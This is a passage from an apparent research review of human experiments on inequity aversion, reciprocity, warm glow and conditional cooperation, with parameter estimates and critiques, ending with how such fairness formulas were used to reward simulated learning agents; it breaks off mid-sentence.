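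Of the 145 separate estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative. A negative α means that people would give something up to help a person who is already better off. The median is only 0.12, lower than the mean, which a few very large values pull up. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy (α) is at least as strong as guilt (β), but α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs. The correlation between α and β is only 0.04.

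Estimates of α and β depend heavily on the task. When one person chooses between ways of dividing money, Nunnari and Pozzi put α at about 0.24 and β at 0.37. In games where the other player also makes decisions, α rises to about 0.83 and β falls to 0.23. In the ultimatum game, those two values of α correspond to lowest acceptable offers of 1.6 and 3.1 out of 10. One explanation is that α in games reflects reciprocity as well as envy. Another is that players see each other as opponents.

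Estimates also differ by location, with a β of about 0.48 in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, compared with 0.28 in northern Europe and the United States. Some regions had few studies, though, and most participants in every region were students.

Selective publication could have distorted the averages. Imprecise estimates with a large negative α are missing from the literature, as one would expect if researchers had left odd results unpublished. Correcting for this lowers the mean α to 0.34 and raises the mean β to 0.40, so guilt exceeds envy. Nunnari and Pozzi still find no compelling evidence of bias, partly because some experiments could not have produced the missing values. One common design limits estimates of α to between 0 and 4.5, and of β to between 0 and 1. No estimate in the collection has a β above 1, the point at which a person would throw away their own money just to be less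 far ahead, but this design could not have produced one.

Under the linear formula, a dictator gives only if β is above 0.5, so a dictator with the average β of 0.331 gives nothing. Agents that all had the human average would therefore share less than people do. The 1999 population avoids this problem by mixing people with high and low values of β.

### The same person in different games

A formula can correctly predict a group's average behavior while being wrong about every member. Experimenters therefore need the same people to play several games to test whether a person's α and β carry over from one game to another. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 non-economics students play four games without learning any results until the end. They excluded 11 students whose choices did not yield clear parameters.

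They measured α from the lowest ultimatum offer each person would accept. They measured β with a modified dictator game, in which the dictator made 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player and an equal payoff for both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. A dictator who is indifferent between the unequal split and £x each has β = 1 − x/20. Someone who would accept as little as £8 each instead has a β of about 0.6.

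As a group, these students roughly resembled the population that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The distribution of α (envy) did not differ significantly from theirs, although 56% of the students had a β (guilt) of 0.5 or above, compared with the assumed 40%. The assumptions about how α and β relate within individuals were less accurate. The two were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 students had a higher β than α.

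Blanco and colleagues then used each person's parameters to predict their behavior in other games. Someone with β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game. There were 33 such students, close to the total of 29 who offered half. But only 18 of those 33 offered half, compared with 11 of the 26 students with a lower β, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

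The public goods game gave the same result. Each pound in the pot returned £0.70 to each of the two players, so the model predicts that anyone with β below 0.3 would contribute nothing. The totals were close, with 20 people below that value and 17 who contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 did contribute.

The parameters did help to predict individual choices in one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, but the model overestimated how many students would cooperate. It predicts that a second mover who sees the other player cooperate will also cooperate if β is above 0.3. That condition held for 41 of the 61 students (67%), but only 38% of the 61 cooperated.

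Wrong beliefs about other players could explain some of these failures, since a player's best choice often depends on what others will do. But the formula also fails if the students are assumed to have correct beliefs. It implies that none of them would have contributed to the pot if they had known how α and β were distributed among them, and 44 did contribute. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others.

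### Equality, the total, or the worst-off

People who give to someone poorer might care about equality, raising the total payoff, or helping whoever has least. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) tried to separate these motives with about 380 students of economics and business. Each student chose between ways of paying three people, all of which gave the chooser the same amount. According to Fehr and Charness, the total and the payoff of the worst-off person mattered substantially, while overall inequality had no significant effect.

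Results depended on who took part. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) found that a majority of economics and business students preferred a larger total to more equality, but that students of other subjects and junior bank employees mostly preferred equality. The choices also cost participants nothing, so they showed which outcome people preferred but not how much they would pay for it. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, 69% of participants preferred 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player to 400 each. Even a completely selfish person could have chosen this, because they received 400 either way. When helping cost them 25, 50% still did it. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, these people have an α below about −0.07, which is the opposite of envy.

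In a recent experiment by Stringhi (2026), the motives conflict and money is at stake. Sixty-four pairs of students played a trust game for eight rounds, with a new partner each round. The first player could stop, which gave both players €4, or continue. If the first player continued, the second could share, for €8 each, or take €11 and leave the first player nothing. A second version doubled the first player's payoffs, to €8 for stopping and €16 if the second player shared, but kept the second player's payoffs the same.

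Stringhi wanted to compare inequity aversion with guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down relative to what they expected. This differs from the motive behind the guilt parameter β, which concerns only being ahead. Suppose the first player expects sharing with a probability of one half. Taking then disappoints that player by €4 in the original version and by €8 in the new one. A guilt-averse second player should therefore share more often in the new version, while an inequity-averse one should share less often. In the original version, an inequity-averse second player prefers sharing if 8 is greater than 11 − 11β, so β has to be above 0.27. In the new version, sharing leaves the second player €8 behind and is worth only 8 − 8α, so at the average α of 0.467, β has to be above 0.61.

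Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and first players chose to continue less than half as often. This is evidence against guilt aversion as the main motive in this game. It is also evidence against a simple concern for the total payoff or for the worst-off player, because sharing in the new version raised the total from €11 to €24 and the lowest payoff from 0 to €8. The result is more surprising because over 80% of the second players studied economics, finance or management, and students of these subjects had cared least about equality in the earlier experiments. Individual behavior again fit the pattern less clearly than the average did. By Stringhi's classification, about one second player in seven behaved as an inequity-averse person would, and almost none as a guilt-averse person would.

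### Types of people

If people differ this much, a few types may describe them better than an average. In a test by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer, people choose between an equal split and a series of unequal ones, at varying cost to themselves. Their choices show whether they value the other person's payoff positively or negatively when they have more than that person and when they have less. Fehr and Charness bring together results from this test and from three studies in which a clustering algorithm identified types from the data.

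| Samples | Inequity-averse | Altruistic | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples, Kerschbamer's test | 7–12% | 28–50% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Four broad population samples, Kerschbamer's test | 23–68% | 12–47% | 8–14% | 5–20% |
| Three broad population samples, clustering | 37–51% | 30–34% | no separate group | 15–33% |

Inequity aversion is thus rare among students and common in the wider population, while the reverse is true of selfishness. This seems to conflict with Nunnari and Pozzi, who found no difference between students and other people. But their comparison was imprecise. The estimated difference in α was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, so the true difference could be large. The studies also measure different things. Kerschbamer's test counts how many people lean towards equality, regardless of how much they would pay for it.

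The shares also depend on the country and the method. Kerschbamer's test classified 23% of a Danish sample as inequity-averse, compared with 65% of a German one. The clustering algorithm put the Danish share at 37%.

Types with opposite preferences can also cancel out in an average. Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce one estimate from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), who found three types. α was −0.159 for 40.5% of people, −0.065 for 47.4%, and 0.437 for 12.1%. When behind, someone of the most generous type would pay up to 19 cents to give the other person a dollar, while someone of the envious type would pay up to 30 cents to take a dollar away. The average α is −0.042, which would suggest that people hardly care either way.

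Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) added a homo moralis term to the Fehr-Schmidt formula, and their estimates have since become a human benchmark for language models. Nunnari and Pozzi took 21 values of α from a 2021 version of this work. Their average α was 0.47 when they adjusted for many values coming from one source and 0.30 when they did not, and they cite these 21 values as an example of why. The participants behind the benchmark were therefore probably less envious than those in the average study. The benchmark's α and β also need careful interpretation, because the extra term can account for some behaviour that the plain formula would attribute to envy or guilt.

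### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose the numbers to fit?

The game theorists Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in claiming too much from too little data. They objected that the ultimatum game does not determine the distribution of α and β, so Fehr and Schmidt had been free in 1999 to pick one that suited the other games. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model", since three later papers on employment and other contracts used a different distribution, in which 60% of people were selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

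Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. They had looked for one that was consistent with the ultimatum game and then checked it against four other games, a test they called "rather crude" at the time. They said they used the same two types in all three contract papers, instead of the original four, because working through those games with four types was too tedious.

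The reply concedes the main point, that the 1999 numbers were an illustration rather than a measurement. Blanco and colleagues later gave a reason to distrust the β values in particular. In their experiment with students, offering half was most profitable even for a selfish proposer, so such offers do not reveal how much guilt a proposer feels.

The check against the four other games was weaker than it looks. Both sides came to agree that in the two market games, and in the public goods game without fines, the formula does no better than assuming everyone is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt answer that their version is still preferable because it explains selfish-looking behaviour without that assumption. The formula does better only in the public goods game with fines. But if enough people are willing to punish, it allows every level of contribution from nothing to the whole endowment, so hardly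 any result could have contradicted it.

This also weakens one of Fehr and Schmidt's counterarguments. Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring to the laboratory, and the way the experiment is presented triggers one norm or another. Fehr and Schmidt object that this account fits any result, because nobody has listed the norms or explained which presentation triggers which. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Fehr and Schmidt's own account of the game with fines.

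Their better defence is a prediction that does not depend on the disputed numbers. In one of the contract experiments, an employer could either pay a generous wage in advance and hope for effort, or promise a voluntary bonus to be paid afterwards. The formula implies that bonus contracts do better whatever the mix of selfish and fair-minded people, and employers chose bonus contracts in 87.8% of cases. With the two-type population, the formula also predicted average effort closely (5.4, against 5.2 observed), but it underestimated the average bonus (6.2, against 10.4 observed).

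Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the critique "deeply flawed" and pointed to many other experiments that support the motive. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked noted that neither reply disputed any of their statements of fact.

Both sides can be right, because they were defending different claims. The later estimates support the existence of inequality aversion. They also happen to be close to the 1999 average for β (guilt), which was 0.315 compared with Nunnari and Pozzi's 0.331. But the 1999 average for α (envy), 0.85, was nearly twice the later figure, and the assumption that envy outweighs guilt did not hold up. A designer who copies α and β from the 1999 table is using values chosen to illustrate the model.

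### Merit and luck

In most of these experiments, the experimenter provides the money and nobody has done anything to deserve it, so an equal split is the obvious standard of fairness. The standard changes when people earn the money. Fehr and Charness describe experiments in which dictators keep more if they produced the money themselves and give more if the recipient produced it.

Cappelen and colleagues (2007) asked what people consider fair when both effort and luck play a part. Two players each received the same endowment and decided how much to invest. By chance, one player's investment might quadruple while the other's only doubled. One of them then divided the joint proceeds. Suppose both start with 100. One invests 100 at the high rate and produces 400, and the other invests 50 at the low rate and produces 100. There are at least four defensible ways to divide the 500:

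| Principle | Lucky, larger investor | Unlucky, smaller investor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the proceeds | 250 | 250 |
| Equal final wealth, counting money not invested (Fehr and Schmidt) | 275 | 225 |
| Shares in proportion to investment | 333 | 167 |
| Each keeps what they produced | 400 | 100 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of their participants favoured equal shares, 38.1% favoured shares in proportion to investment, and 18.4% thought people should keep what they produced. A person in the last group who gives nothing away may look selfish in the data while following a principle of fairness.

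The balance between these principles varies greatly around the world. Almås and colleagues ran an experiment in which 65,800 people in 60 countries decided whether to redistribute money between a worker who had $6 and one who had nothing. When the difference came from performance rather than a lottery, people left inequality 26 points higher on the Gini index (where 0 is full equality and 100 means one person has everything). Making redistribution costly, so that the richer worker lost $2 for every $1 that reached the poorer one, added only 5 points. But in India and China merit made almost no difference, and close to 75% of people let the winner keep the money even after a lottery. In Canada, Australia and Norway only 10 to 15% did.

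The deciders had nothing to gain or lose, so these results show what people think is fair, not what they would pay for it. They still show how much the formula leaves out by not distinguishing payoff differences due to work from those due to luck.

People are not very good at separating merit from luck. In several recent experiments that Fehr and Charness review, most people judged merit by performance, even when they knew that one worker faced worse conditions and would otherwise have done better. A formula that added merit as people judge it would include the same mistake.

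### Destroying other people's money

The formula predicts that people who are behind will sometimes pay to destroy the other person's money. At α = 0.467, they will pay a dollar if it destroys at least $3.14. It predicts that people who are level or ahead will never do this, since it would only add guilt.

Economists study inequality aversion with money-burning games, in which players can reduce each other's earnings without gaining anything. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined the results of 93 studies of destructive behaviour with 22,200 participants. In the money-burning games, players destroyed something in 28% of decisions, and on average they destroyed about a fifth of what they could have. Players put at a disadvantage by chance destroyed earnings more often, as the formula for inequality aversion implies.

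Other findings fit the formula less well. People destroyed more of an outsider's money than of an insider's, although the formula does not include group membership. Across all the games, players who were ahead by chance still destroyed something in about 19% of decisions. The rate was highest, at 41%, in treatments without any inequality. Karakostas and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such raw comparisons, because the treatments differed in many other ways. Some players may also have destroyed money first because they expected others to destroy theirs. Even so, envy as the formula defines it can't be the only reason people destroy each other's money.

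Players chose destruction in 60% of decisions in vendetta games, where two people take turns to hurt each other, but in only 14% when they could punish and retaliate after a public goods game or a similar dilemma. An estimate of α from one of these settings would be a poor guide to behavior in the other.

### Averages, individuals and new situations

The estimates are most useful for describing groups in tasks like those that produced them. Kerschbamer's test classified 65% of a German panel as inequity-averse in 2016 and 68% in 2018. A designer who wants a simulated group to divide money roughly as Germans do could draw each agent's type using those shares as probabilities. A group of identical agents with average parameters would behave differently.

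For individuals, the evidence supports much narrower claims. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found that people who were selfish when dividing unearned money were also very selfish when dividing earned money, so a person's preference type can carry over between two similar tasks. Blanco and colleagues compared tasks that differed more and found that choices in one were much weaker predictors of choices in another. An α measured from someone's ultimatum responses summarizes those responses reasonably well, but the designer of a personal assistant should not assume that it describes how the owner would want to share work or credit.

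Even the group averages are unreliable in new situations. The narrow ranges around Nunnari and Pozzi's means show how precisely the means are estimated, and a new estimate can fall far outside them. Their simpler statistical model puts the mean α at 0.30, with a variance between estimates of 0.338. If estimates follow a bell curve, as that model assumes, about 95% of new estimates of α would lie between −0.85 and 1.45. For β the range is roughly −0.2 to 0.8. These ranges include people who help the better-off at their own expense, people who pay to hurt them, dictators who give half and dictators who give nothing. The estimates also come from short tasks with small sums of money, and none of the studies measured how much inequality people would accept over a thousand steps of picking apples and cleaning a river.

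## Human experiments on reciprocity, warm glow and conditional cooperation

Reciprocity, warm glow and conditional cooperation each depend on something other than the final payoffs. To detect any of them, an experimenter has to vary that factor while holding the final payoffs fixed. This is hard to do, and in each case a simpler explanation has not been ruled out.

### The same offer with different alternatives

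In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) reduced the ultimatum game to a choice between two offers. In all four of their games, the proposer could keep 8 and offer 2, and only the alternative offer differed.

| The proposer's other option (proposer, responder) | Responders who reject the 8-2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
| 8, 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
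| 10, 0 | 9% |

In all four games, accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8, and rejecting gives both nothing. A utility function that depends only on the two payoffs therefore implies the same choice in every game. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth 0, so everyone with an α above ⅓ rejects, whatever alternative the proposer turned down. Adding random mistakes can't explain different rejection rates, because mistakes should be equally common in all four games.

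Reciprocity easily explains the differences in rejection rates. A proposer who passes over an even split looks greedy, while one who could have kept everything looks almost generous. But 18% of responders rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, so they can't have been punishing the proposer's intentions. The experiment rules out the view that only payoffs matter, but payoffs may still matter.

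Experiments can also remove intentions by letting a random device make the first move. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Theo Offerman in which the first move either helped or hurt the responder, who could then give up one unit to raise or lower the first mover's payoff by four. After a hurtful move, 83% of responders retaliated if the first mover had chosen it, compared with 17% if the device had. After a helpful move, 75% rewarded the first mover if he or she had chosen it, compared with 50% if the device had. With only 12 observations, the difference for helpful moves could easily be due to chance.

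The same asymmetry appears when people work for pay. In one field experiment, the employer advertised a job at a projected €15 an hour. Workers who received €10 produced 21% less than those paid €15, while workers who received €20 produced about the same as those paid €15. In another, workers who had expected $12 at most and got $20 produced 27% more than a control group in the first hour and a half, 11% more in the next, and almost nothing extra after lunch. The form of the gift matters too. A thermos flask worth €7 raised output by about 25%, but €7 in cash raised it by only 5%.

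Inequality aversion is the main alternative to reciprocity as an explanation for why people return kindness. In laboratory versions of the employment relationship, a generous wage puts the worker ahead of the employer, so a worker with a positive guilt parameter has a reason to put in effort whether or not the wage was meant kindly. Gary Charness found that high wages produced about as much effort when a random device had set them as when an employer had. Low wages produced less effort when an employer had chosen them. Fehr and Charness think inequality aversion may explain why gifts work better in the laboratory than in the field, where the employer is usually an organisation rather than a particular person the worker could be ahead of. A study that estimated both motives in a representative Dutch sample found that inequality aversion tended to matter more than intentions.

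### Beliefs that nobody observed

These experiments show that intentions matter, but they are a much weaker test of the reciprocity formulas, because the formulas depend on what players expected of each other and the experimenter sees only what they did. A worker who does not respond to a raise may not be reciprocal, or may have thought the raise corrected a mistake in the advertisement. Fehr and Charness complain that experimenters have usually decided for themselves which acts were kind. Offerman instead recorded responders' emotions and found that deliberate harm provoked much stronger feelings than accidental harm, while deliberate and accidental help felt about equally good. In a later field study, workers increased their effort after a raise only if they thought it made their pay fairer and had behaved reciprocally in a separate laboratory test.

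Asking people about their beliefs creates another problem, because someone who has just been unkind may report low expectations to justify it. An experimenter can instead tell a player what the partner expects, but this may also reveal what most people consider normal, and the player may respond to that norm.

The models also tend to have several equilibria, some of them odd. In the game where the alternative is an even split, Rabin's formula allows an equilibrium in which the proposer makes the 8-2 offer knowing that the responder will reject it, because each is hostile to the other. Fehr and Charness ask why anyone would make such an offer. When beliefs are unobserved and several equilibria are possible, a theorist can often fit some version of the model to the data afterwards.

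How much weight participants give to intentions may also depend on where they live. Anthropologists asked people in many societies to judge accidental and deliberate harm, and found that intent mattered a lot in Western populations and less in many others. Very little is known about how reciprocity varies across the general population of any country.

### The crowding-out test

A pure altruist who is taxed to fund a charity cuts their voluntary gift by the amount of the tax, so crowding out is 100%. A donor who cares only about warm glow cuts their gift slightly because the tax leaves them poorer, so crowding out is close to zero. Crowding out between these two levels suggests a mixture of both motives.

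James Andreoni (1993) tested for crowding out in a public goods game whose payoffs gave even selfish players a reason to contribute. Players in one condition chose freely how much to contribute, while those in the other had to contribute two tokens and could add more. Complete crowding out would have reduced voluntary contributions by two tokens, but they fell by about 1.4, or 71% of that amount. Warm glow could explain the difference, but so could mistakes, because players who had to contribute at least two tokens could err upwards more easily than downwards. Some players may also have been reciprocating, since contributions benefited the other players.

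Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) ran an experiment that removed the altruistic motive for giving. Each participant received $10 and chose a charity, which was certain to get $10 in total. For every dollar the participant donated, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so a pure altruist would keep the money. Yet about 57% of participants donated, and the average gift was $2. This is the most direct evidence for warm glow, although some participants may have donated to save the experimenters money, or because they felt that an experiment about charity called for a donation.

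Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) saw a deeper problem, which is that the amount of crowding out depends on how much others already give. Suppose a donor's utility is

U = ln c + 0.5 · ln G + 0.1 · ln g,

where c is what the donor keeps, g is the donor's gift and G is the total the charity receives. The donor's income and the gifts of others add up to 50. If others give 4, the donor gives about 15, and each further dollar moved from the donor to the charity by taxation reduces the gift by about 85 cents. If others give 18, the donor gives about 6, and the next taxed dollar reduces the gift by only 44 cents. The preferences are identical in both cases. When the charity already has plenty, an extra dollar does little good there, and warm glow becomes a larger part of the reason to give. A single measure of crowding out therefore can't reveal how strong warm glow is.

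"Why Do People Give? Testing Pure and Impure Altruism" measured crowding out, the amount by which people reduce their own gifts when others give more, at both a low and a high level of giving by others. Each participant could buy books for a child whose family home had been damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed amount for that child and there were no other donors, so participants knew exactly what their gift would add. Crowding out was smaller when the foundation gave more, as expected if people give out of both altruism and warm glow. But warm glow was weak, and altruism explained most of the giving.

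The 2008 and 2017 results are compatible if warm glow matters most when a gift makes little difference. Crumpler and Grossman's participants couldn't make any difference, and a donor to a large national charity makes very little. A gift to one child with a small budget makes a large difference. If so, a warm-glow weight estimated in one setting could be badly wrong in another.

### Not wanting to know

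If warm glow is partly the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, people might protect that pleasure by not finding out how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) offered dictators 6 for option A or 5 for option B. In the open version, A gave the other person 1 and B gave 5, and 74% of dictators chose B. In the hidden version, the other person's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, and dictators could find out which by clicking a box, at no cost.

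Only half of the dictators who faced the original payoffs clicked to see what the other person would get, and all the others took the 6. As a result, just 37.5% chose the fair option, although it cost them as much as in the open version. A person who cares about the other's payoff should want the free information, since it might change their choice. Some dictators who would have been fair if they had known the other's payoff apparently preferred not to find out.

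Later work has weakened this finding considerably. In a meta-analysis of similar experiments with about 6,500 participants, hiding the information reduced fair choices from 57% to 41%. Zachary Grossman found that about 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the truth, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to avoid it. Much of what looks like self-deception may therefore be reluctance to click. Exley and Kessler (2023) had impartial people divide money between two others. These people had no selfishness to hide, so protecting their self-image gave them no reason to avoid the information, yet only 14% to 34% of the avoidance went away, depending on the study. Exley and Kessler attribute most of the rest to inattention, confusion, laziness and a dislike of trading off one person against another.

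Being seen by others has a stronger effect. In a public goods game that Fehr and Charness describe, average contributions doubled from 34% to 68% of the endowment when players had to open their envelopes in front of the room and write the amount on a blackboard. In a dictator game with public outcomes, 57% split the money equally. When there was a 50% chance that the computer would override the decision and give the recipient nothing, 72% of dictators gave nothing, since nobody could tell whether they or the computer had done it. People who give only when others can tell enjoy looking generous, and in most data this motive is hard to distinguish from enjoyment of giving itself.

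### A contribution for every case

In an ordinary public goods game, someone who contributes 10 tokens might be generous, or might expect everyone else to contribute 10. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these explanations by asking players how much they would contribute given what others gave. Players were in groups of four and had 20 tokens each, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. They first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table with their contribution for each whole-number average the others might give, from 0 to 20.

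To make people take both tasks seriously, the experimenters used a die to pick one member of each group. That person's contribution was the amount they had entered in the table for the average that the other three had actually given. Any entry in the table could therefore cost real money. The group played only once, and a selfish player should write 0 in all 21 boxes.

Of the 44 students, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, who wrote down contributions that rose with those of the others, and 13 (30%) wrote 0 throughout. Another 6 (14%) had hump-shaped schedules, which matched the others' contributions up to about half the endowment and then fell. The remaining 3 fitted none of these patterns. Only 4 students matched the others exactly. Fewer than 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average, so when they didn't match the others, they mostly contributed less.

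Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and classified 55% as conditional cooperators, 23% as free riders and 12% as hump-shaped contributors. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found the original result broadly stable. Conditional cooperators made up about 62% of participants on average, and free riding was also common.

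### Generosity towards computers

However, people fill in the table in much the same way when nobody else can benefit. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had participants play with computers and found the same types as in games with people. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. The standard control questions used to check understanding did not guarantee it. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, an experiment from 2010 had already produced a similar result, and about half the players in both experiments were classified as conditional cooperators towards computers.

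Those samples were small, and neither study compared the same person's schedules for human and computer partners. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 participants fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. They told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant would earn anything.

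| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who cares about the others' payoffs should. This criterion is a little strict, because putting a single token into any of the 21 boxes for computers disqualified a participant. But the averages support nearly the same conclusion, since contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people.

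One reply is that participants did understand the game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer a quiz correctly before proceeding, and then found that at most 4% misunderstood. They suggest that people contribute to computers out of habit, following a social norm. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of Wang and colleagues' two experiments, 74% of participants answered wrongly, after passing the quiz, when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. It does not, because each token returns only 0.4 whatever the others do. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that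 Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, so they could not show that their quiz had removed the confusion.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested whether confusion explains conditional cooperation. They told half of their participants that contributing nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did, and explained why. Conditional cooperators made up 67% of the informed participants and 60% of the others, whereas the informed share should have been lower if confusion were behind conditional cooperation. With only 93 participants, however, the experiment could reliably have detected only a drop of at least about 3.8 tokens in the ordinary contribution, from an average of 9.2, so confusion could still account for a good part of what people give.

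Computers may also be a poor stand-in for having no partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* found that people treated a computer much like a human opponent but defected more against a roulette wheel. Those players had no information about how the computer made its choices, whereas the 845 participants knew that theirs chose at random, so this effect can explain only part of the result.

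Habit is a more plausible defence than full understanding, but if people match the contributions of a random number generator out of habit, they may match strangers in a laboratory for the same reason, without caring much about either. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin make this point. A habit of matching still helps predict what people will do in similar games, but it is not evidence for a utility function that includes other people's payoffs.

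### Why contributions decay

In repeated public goods games, contributions nearly always fall. Partial matching is enough to produce this, as in the earlier example of a group that matched 80%. If everyone matches a fraction m and contributions start at g₀, after t rounds of adjustment they are

gₜ = mᵗ · g₀.

With m = 0.8, a contribution that starts at 10 units falls to 10 · 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1, after ten rounds. With m = 0.95 it falls to about 6.0, and it stays level only if m = 1.

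Free riders speed up this decline. If one member of a group of four gives nothing, the other three each see an average contribution from their groupmates that is two thirds of what they gave themselves. With m = 0.8, they cut their contributions by nearly half every round and give about 0.02 units after ten rounds. Even if they match the average exactly, their contributions still fall to 0.17 units.

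Real contributions fall more slowly because people change their expectations gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter had the same students fill in the table and play ten rounds with changing partners, stating each round what they expected others to contribute. New expectations were a weighted average of the old ones and the contributions just observed. If the two weights are equal and people contribute 0.8 of what they expect, contributions shrink by 10% a round instead of 20%, and 10 units become 3.5 after ten rounds. In simulations based on the students' tables and expectations, contributions declined even without free riders.

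The rival explanation for declining contributions is that players begin confused and learn that contributing loses money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the two explanations across 237 published games and concluded that learning explains the decline better. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave.

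Learning alone does not easily explain two other findings. When Andreoni restarted a game in a 1988 experiment, contributions recovered, which should not happen if players had just learned to give nothing. When Gächter and Thöni (2005) grouped the most cooperative participants together, contributions stayed close to the maximum, even though those players had as many chances as anyone to discover that free riding pays. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with what players can observe.

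### How secure each model is

Reciprocity has the strongest support, but mainly in its negative form, the punishment of unkindness. Several experiments held payoffs fixed, changed only what the other person could have done or whether a person had decided at all, and found large differences in punishment. The evidence for rewarding kindness is patchy, and inequality aversion explains some of it. There is less support for the exact formulas than for the motive, because few experiments have measured the beliefs that the formulas depend on.

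Conditional cooperation ranks second. It would rank first for predicting contributions alone, because no other pattern here has been replicated on such a scale. It is a much weaker account of what people want, because most of the pattern remains when random numbers replace the partners. A designer can use the contribution schedule to simulate a human group, but rewarding an agent for following the average schedule would also reward it for letting cooperation decline.

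Warm glow is the least well established of the three motives. People give even when their gift achieves nothing, so some such motive probably exists. But its strength ranges from slight to dominant depending on how much others give, and an audience can double what people contribute. The experiments therefore give the least support to a fixed bonus for each act of giving, which is the simplest version to program.

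## Simulated agents that dislike inequality

*Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to reward much simpler learners than the deep learning agents that played Cleanup ten years later. Each learner adjusted only how much it demanded from a sum of 100. It kept a bell curve of possible demands, and in every round it tried both the centre of the curve and a random draw from it. If the draw brought more utility, the centre moved towards the draw, and otherwise away from it.

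In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learned. The responder had an envy parameter α of 0.6. Where the rules allowed rejection, it rejected any offer below 27.3, because accepting would have given it negative utility.

| Proposer's guilt β | Can the responder reject? | Best offer under the formula | Average offer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | 50 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | no | 0 | 0 |
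| 0.3 | yes | 27.3 | 27.7 |

The proposers found the formula's optimum almost exactly. The proposer with β = 0.3 gave 28 only because the responder could reject the offer, and it kept everything when the responder couldn't. When three players took their shares in turn, the first two learned to take 41 each and leave the last player 18, a little more than the minimum of 15.8 it would have accepted.

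De Jong and colleagues call these solutions "human", but they did not compare the agents with people directly. They argue that the agents match the formula and that the formula matches people. In their summary of the experiments, people offer about 40% on average. With the responder's α at 0.6, no value of β makes a proposer settle on 40%. The best offer under the formula jumps from 27% to 50% as β passes 0.5, and the agents' offers follow the same pattern.

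The formula was also awkward to learn from. A proposer's utility rises with its demand up to the responder's limit, then drops to zero. Learners near this edge could overreact so badly that the centre of their curve jumped to around minus a million. In a second game, two players made demands at the same time and got nothing if the total exceeded 100. With the standard learning rule, the agents failed to hold on to a valid solution in every run. De Jong and colleagues then limited the size of each adjustment and made learners lower their demands after receiving nothing. With both changes, the agents succeeded in every run and demanded about 48 each, but the second change hard-coded part of what they were supposed to learn.

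### When rewards arrive at different times

Each round of bargaining ends with one payoff per player, so the formula applies directly. In Cleanup, agents eat at different times during a long episode. Suppose one agent eats an apple at step 10 and a second agent eats one at step 11. Comparing rewards at each step penalises the first agent for being ahead at step 10 and behind at step 11, although both have eaten one apple by then. On a step when nobody eats, the penalty is zero, even if one agent has eaten a hundred apples and another none.

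Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a running tally that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

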